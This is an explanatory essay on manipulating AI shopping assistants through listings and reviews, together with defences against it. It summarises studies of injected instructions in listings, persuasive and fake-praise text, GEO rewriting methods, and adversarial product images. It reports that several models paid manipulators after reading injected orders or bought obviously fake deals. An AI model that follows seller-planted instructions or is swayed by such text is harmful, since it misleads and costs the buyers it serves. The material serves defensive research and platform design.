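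Discounting and removal also make promotion less profitable. If a detector misses one fake in ten, a false review counts on average for about a quarter of a review under discounting and a tenth under removal. To get the effect of 20 reviews at $3 each, a seller would have to spend about $240 under discounting or $600 under removal, instead of $60. In the earlier example, the $490 profit from promotion on an open site would fall to about $310 under discounting and become a $50 loss under removal. This assumes the platform acts before the false reviews have influenced anyone.

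That loss still includes a $250 expected penalty. Without suspensions, the same seller would make $200 despite the removals, so the platform still needs to suspend sellers it can connect to false feedback. Suitable evidence includes payments to reviewers, recruitment posts like those that He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found on Facebook, or devices shared by the seller and the false accounts. A burst of implausible praise or a count of complaints isn't enough. While it investigates, the platform can leave disputed feedback out of both the ranking and the seller's defect rate. The investigator needs access to both the buyers' records and the seller's, which Amazon's forum representative did not have.

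When a platform removes suspicious reviews, a manipulator can easily see which ones have disappeared and learn which accounts to replace. Discounting reviews reveals less, but honest reviewers may never find out that their reviews barely count, and so never appeal. A platform that discounts reviews without telling the reviewers therefore needs to check a random sample of the discounted reviews itself, because it can't rely on complaints to learn how often it is wrong.

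## Protecting AI assistants that rank from reviews and listings

Most of the manipulation described so far works by adding enough false clicks, orders or ratings to shift an average that the platform acts on. An AI shopping assistant instead retrieves some products and gives their listings and reviews to a language model, which ranks the products or chooses one for the buyer. Sellers write the listings, so a single sentence in one can change the ranking without any fake users.

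This makes manipulation very cheap, because the seller needs only one piece of false feedback, rather than the n in the earlier calculation, and it costs almost nothing. A seller who stands to gain $800 and risks a listing worth $5,000 profits on average unless the chance of losing the listing is at least 16%. Searching for groups of coordinated accounts doesn't help, because the only account involved is the seller's own.

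Many buyers already use such assistants. Affonso (2026) reports in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* that ChatGPT's shopping features are available to more than 700 million weekly users. Adobe expects AI-assisted traffic to US retail sites to rise 130% in the 2026 holiday season, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026).

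### What one sentence is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much a sentence in a product description affects a model's choice. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Over 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, they varied which product had the sentence and which came first. The table gives the price premium that each sentence offset for headphones.

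| Added sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 10.4% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Top best-seller with over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0 or less | 0.0% |

If GPT-4o treated the $33 product from the earlier examples the same way, its seller could call it a best-seller, charge about $37 and still win half of these choices. The profit on each sale would rise from $16 to about $20.

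A model may have a low figure because it is very sensitive to price, even if the sentence does influence it. When prices were equal, Claude Sonnet chose the product with the experts' recommendation at least three times in four, but a small price difference was enough to change its choice. The percentages also changed by several points when the researchers reworded the task.

Buecheler and colleagues assumed that all the sentences were true. A platform therefore can't ban sentences like these without also silencing honest best-sellers.

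Praise in reviews has a similar effect. For *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 131,459 reviews from the Chinese retailers JD.com and Taobao, and found that only about a fifth of the text they sampled discussed any concrete feature of a product. They then took the product that a model had ranked last and added a sentence of praise, with no new information, to some of its reviews. The more reviews they changed, the higher the product ranked, with both models they tested (GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5). A seller can't edit other people's reviews, but might get a similar result by buying new ones.

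### Persuasion and injected instructions

Some sellers give the model orders instead of trying to persuade it. They do this with injected instructions, which are text in a listing written to look like commands from the assistant's operator. The model may follow them because the operator's real commands also reach it as text.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of manipulation in a simulated market. AI assistants looked for restaurants or contractors on behalf of customers, talked to AI agents representing the businesses, and paid for an order. Some businesses' descriptions contained false claims about awards or popularity, or scare stories about competitors. Others contained injected instructions, which either simply told the assistant to choose the business or combined promotion with sabotage through a false emergency warning that competitors were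 closed or under investigation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted well. They usually sent the manipulator less than one of three possible payments, though Gemini sent an average of 1.6 after the false emergency warning in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent the manipulator every payment after reading an injected instruction. False awards and invented popularity also worked on the two small models.

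All the models, including those that resisted manipulation, also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price. A platform could remove this advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and then passing them on together in random order.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several newer generations. But newer models aren't necessarily safe, because empty praise worked on one of them, GPT-5.5. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) sent nine models on 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips where they could buy an obviously fake deal. Only Claude Opus never bought it. The choice of model therefore still matters a lot, and a platform should repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

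### Rewriting a listing until it ranks higher

Published methods for manipulating these rankings are hard to compare because each research group used its own data and prompts. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, tested 15 of them under the same conditions. (GEO, or generative engine optimization, means editing content so that AI systems show it more prominently.) They used 729 target items in lists of seven to ten, most of them products, and took each item's median rank over ten random orders of the list. In a list of L items, the gain is

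(rank before − rank after) / (L − 1)

so a gain of 0.18 in a list of ten is about 1.6 places. The table shows results for the main ranker, Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show the effect of two filters. One is a language model that judges whether a description contains content meant to influence a ranking system, with a threshold at which it also flags 6% of the original descriptions. The other searches for promotional words.

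| Method | Access to the ranker | Gain | Flagged by the judge | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings optimized with the model's weights (three methods) | Full | 0.01 to 0.03 | 55% to 100% | None |
| Persuasive text written in one attempt | None | 0.05 | 15% | 0.03 |
| Repeated search, text written by Llama | Can submit lists and see ranks | 0.18 | 60% | 0.05 |
| Repeated search, text written by Qwen | Can submit lists and see ranks | 0.18 | 22% | 0.08 |
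| Rewrite in several styles at once | None | 0.13 | 31% | 0.02 |
| Rewrite in a confident tone | None | 0.08 | 10% | 0.04 |

The methods with full access to the model were the weakest, probably because their garbled strings were tuned to a prompt that the platform didn't use. Feedback helped the attacker most. The repeated search ran the ranker an average of 74 times for each target, so a platform could hinder it by limiting how often someone can test small changes to the same listing. This would only partly protect the platform, because texts developed on Llama also worked on three other models. The same texts had the least effect on GPT-4o mini, with an average gain of about 0.1.

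All four rankers were small models, so the results are a better guide to the order of the methods than to the gains to expect on a leading assistant. Even on one model, the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up. When Nimase and colleagues tested the texts from one earlier method with their own script instead of the original one, the gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. A platform therefore has to measure the effect with its own prompt and lists.

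### Altered product pictures

Attackers can use images alone to fool assistants that process pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) changed photographs so slightly that people still saw the same object, but a model identified a different one. They tuned the changes on freely available image models, and the altered photographs also fooled commercial systems whose inner workings they didn't know.

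To test promotion, the researchers altered a photograph of a $50 watch so that AI models would identify it as a Rolex. All the models they tested had preferred a $440 Casio G-Shock, but all of them recommended the $50 watch once its picture was altered. To test sabotage, the researchers altered a picture of a $400 Apple Watch so that the models would identify it as a toy watch made of candy, and most of the models switched to a $280 Samsung. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can shop for its user, recommended a real candy watch from a page of Amazon results after the researchers altered the candy watch's picture to be identified as an Apple Watch.

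The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus. They were current in early 2026 but are at least one generation behind the leading models at the end of the year. Zhang and colleagues expect models to stay vulnerable, because attackers have quickly broken most of the defences proposed over the past decade.

The shopping tests are single demonstrations with pictures the researchers selected by hand, so they don't give a success rate. A seller can normally change only its own pictures, so this kind of sabotage is most plausible where several sellers can edit the same product page, or where the assistant collects pictures from the open web.

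The attack is weaker on pictures with prominent text, which the models read separately. A model's explanation of its choice can also expose the attack. Grok, for example, recommended a pair of worn-out shoes as Nike Air Jordans. A platform can therefore have the model name the brand and product type in each picture, then compare the answer with the listing. A $50 watch that the model identifies as a Rolex should go to a human reviewer.

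### Assistants in everyday use

It is harder to tell how often manipulation succeeds on assistants that people use. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test by the company Podqi, which asked three assistants where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites that impersonated a real retailer, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of those answers, 57% recommended the risky shop and 9% warned the shopper away. The test doesn't establish whether the shops had tailored their text to the assistants or just appeared in the search results.

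Deliberate manipulation has worked in demonstrations. A BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater, a claim he had made up. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites attacks that biased the answers of Bing Copilot and Perplexity. It also cites research showing that the search stage of such systems filters out the old tricks for deceiving search engines, but text aimed at the language model still works.

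Sellers as a group may gain nothing from such attacks. Buecheler and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which recommendation rates fell for every product as more sellers attacked. Each seller may still feel forced to join in, as with fake orders.

### Reading for persuasion

Text that raises a product's ranking is often an argument for the product rather than a description of it. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a listing for an engine hose. Added text about trying several brands and finding the competitors' hoses inferior moved the hose from tenth place to first.

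SCI-Defense has a language model score each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. The overall score is the weighted average of the five or, if it is higher, a score based on the strongest device alone. When the strongest device scores m, and m is at least 0.65, that second score is

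0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

The system moves a listing to the bottom if its overall score reaches 0.55. A single device scored at 0.8 brings the overall score to 0.59, which is enough, while one at 0.7 brings it to 0.53, which normally isn't. The platform can therefore usually tell a seller which device caused the demotion. But a listing that uses all five devices moderately, at 0.5 each, scores 0.5 overall and passes. Two smaller checks look for unnatural strings and for text stuffed with search terms.

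| What the attacker added | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning that ends in the product | 89.6% |
| Invented testimonials with comparisons | 96.2% |
| False authority or invented popularity | 100% |
| Invented quotations | 69.8% |
| Exaggerated specifications | 30.8% |
| Made-up statistics | 2.7% |
| A confident tone | 2.1% |
| A list of every possible use | 0.8% |

SCI-Defense wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. Among the attacks in the first two rows, 467 had pushed their product or page into the top three, and SCI-Defense stopped 449 of them. In a smaller test, paraphrasing or shortening every listing stopped a similar share, but between 4.0 and 4.5% of the honest items lost their top-three places as a result. SCI-Defense displaced only 0.6% of them.

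The last rows of the table show the main weakness, which is that plain inflation contains no argument for the judge to find. Listing every possible use for a product still improved its rank in 17.5% of searches. The judge in GEO-Bench flagged 74% of rewrites with added statistics, perhaps because it answered a broader question and its threshold allowed more false alarms. It still missed nine in ten of the confident rewrites.

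The high detection rates may also be somewhat optimistic. GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the items and acted as the judge, and a model may find text from its own family easier to recognize. The attackers also didn't know about the defence. A seller whose listing drops in the ranking can rewrite it and try again. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, a seller who tries seven times has a better than even chance of passing at least once. A platform should therefore count how often it flags each seller, and limit how often a seller can change a listing after a flag.

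### Instructions, claims and outside evidence

The natural remedy for injected instructions is to keep the seller's text separate from the instructions given to the assistant, so that the model treats the text only as material to evaluate. The platform can also limit the damage if this fails, for example by having the buyer confirm each payment. But neither measure stops the text from persuading the model. Yu and colleagues point out that an attack may contain no instruction, and that honest text is supposed to help the model choose the best item.

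Another approach is to change what the model reads. Sieve, the part of ANTIDOTE that handles reviews, extracts claims about concrete features, discards everything else and counts each claim only once. "The battery lasts two days" has the same weight whether one reviewer says so or 50 do. When every review of the last-ranked product contained empty praise, the product rose only two places under the full ANTIDOTE system. Without the step that merges repeated claims, it rose 13 places on GPT-5.5 and 17 on Qwen3.5.

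Invented claims about features are harder to stop. The next table shows how many places the last-ranked product in a list of roughly 50 gained when Hou and colleagues added such claims to some or all of its reviews.

| Defence | GPT-5.5, 20% of reviews | GPT-5.5, all reviews | Qwen3.5, 20% of reviews | Qwen3.5, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 40 | 18 | 44 |
| Protective wording in the prompt | 12 | 37 | 16 | 39 |
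| SCI-Defense | 13 | 32 | 14 | 35 |
| SafeGEO, another defence for AI recommenders | 10 | 30 | 13 | 30 |
| Sieve | 10 | 14 | 12 | 16 |

Telling the model to be careful barely helped. Sieve removed most of the advantage of repeating a lie, but a lie told once still worked. Sieve also discards the number of honest reviewers who report the same fault, so a platform would have to supply that information separately, for example as a return rate.

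Yu and colleagues propose a second reader that checks claims against the catalogue. If a seller calls a jacket waterproof but the manufacturer's data lists it as water-resistant, the assistant can ignore the claim. This works only if someone other than the seller supplied the data. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yu, 2026) studies marketplaces where AI agents write the listings and the platform has no independent record of the products. The agents invented features freely when lying had no penalty, but did so much less once a reputation penalty reduced the sales of agents that lied.

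The strongest evidence comes from signals that the seller doesn't write, such as completed orders, returns and photographs taken by the platform. A platform could use the text only to decide whether a product fits the buyer's request, then rank the products that fit by these signals. A seller could still place fake orders, but each would cost about $17 in the earlier example, while adding a sentence to the text costs nothing. The platform could then also use the robust algorithms and account checks described earlier.

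### When the platform's ranking makes manipulation worse

These defences assume that the platform wants the assistant to choose well. Affonso simulated a platform that earns money from sellers' bids for higher rankings. Six sellers learned by trial and error how much to bid and how aggressively to word their descriptions, while the platform learned how to rank them. An AI assistant then chose a product for the buyer. Consumer surplus, measured as the chosen product's quality minus its price, depended on which participants were learning.

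| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | 9.6% higher |
| Platform only | 0.222 | 27.0% lower |
| Both | 0.191 | 37.1% lower |

If the two effects simply added up, the loss with both learning would be 17.4%. Affonso calls the larger loss vertical tacit collusion. The platform and the sellers never communicate, but both learn to profit from the assistant's tendency to choose products near the top. When the platform ranked by quality, the sellers' wording did no harm, because better sellers could afford more of it. When the platform ranked only by bids, the sellers' tactics reduced consumer surplus by 69.2%. Affonso describes this as an on-off switch, but tested no weight on bids between two-thirds and full, so the harm may grow gradually within that range.

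The simulation assumes that the assistant is a fixed formula, not a language model, and that it always buys something. It also assumes that the platform earns only from bids and never loses customers through bad recommendations. The formula gives position far more influence than quality and price. With its published values, the best product scores only 0.054 more than the worst on quality and price, while being listed first adds 1.30.

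Measurements of position bias vary widely. In the benchmark that Affonso's values come from, Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked the first of two products in 56% of trials, and the stronger models in *Magentic Marketplace* showed almost no preference for any position in the search results. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but it clearly depends on bias. When Affonso removed the assistant's biases, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

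An assistant can reduce position bias by ranking the same products several times in different random orders and combining the results. Nimase and colleagues used ten orders, which requires ten model runs instead of one. A platform that sells the top places also has little reason to make its own assistant ignore placement. Affonso therefore proposes, among other measures, barring a company from running the marketplace, its ranking and an affiliated shopping assistant at the same time.
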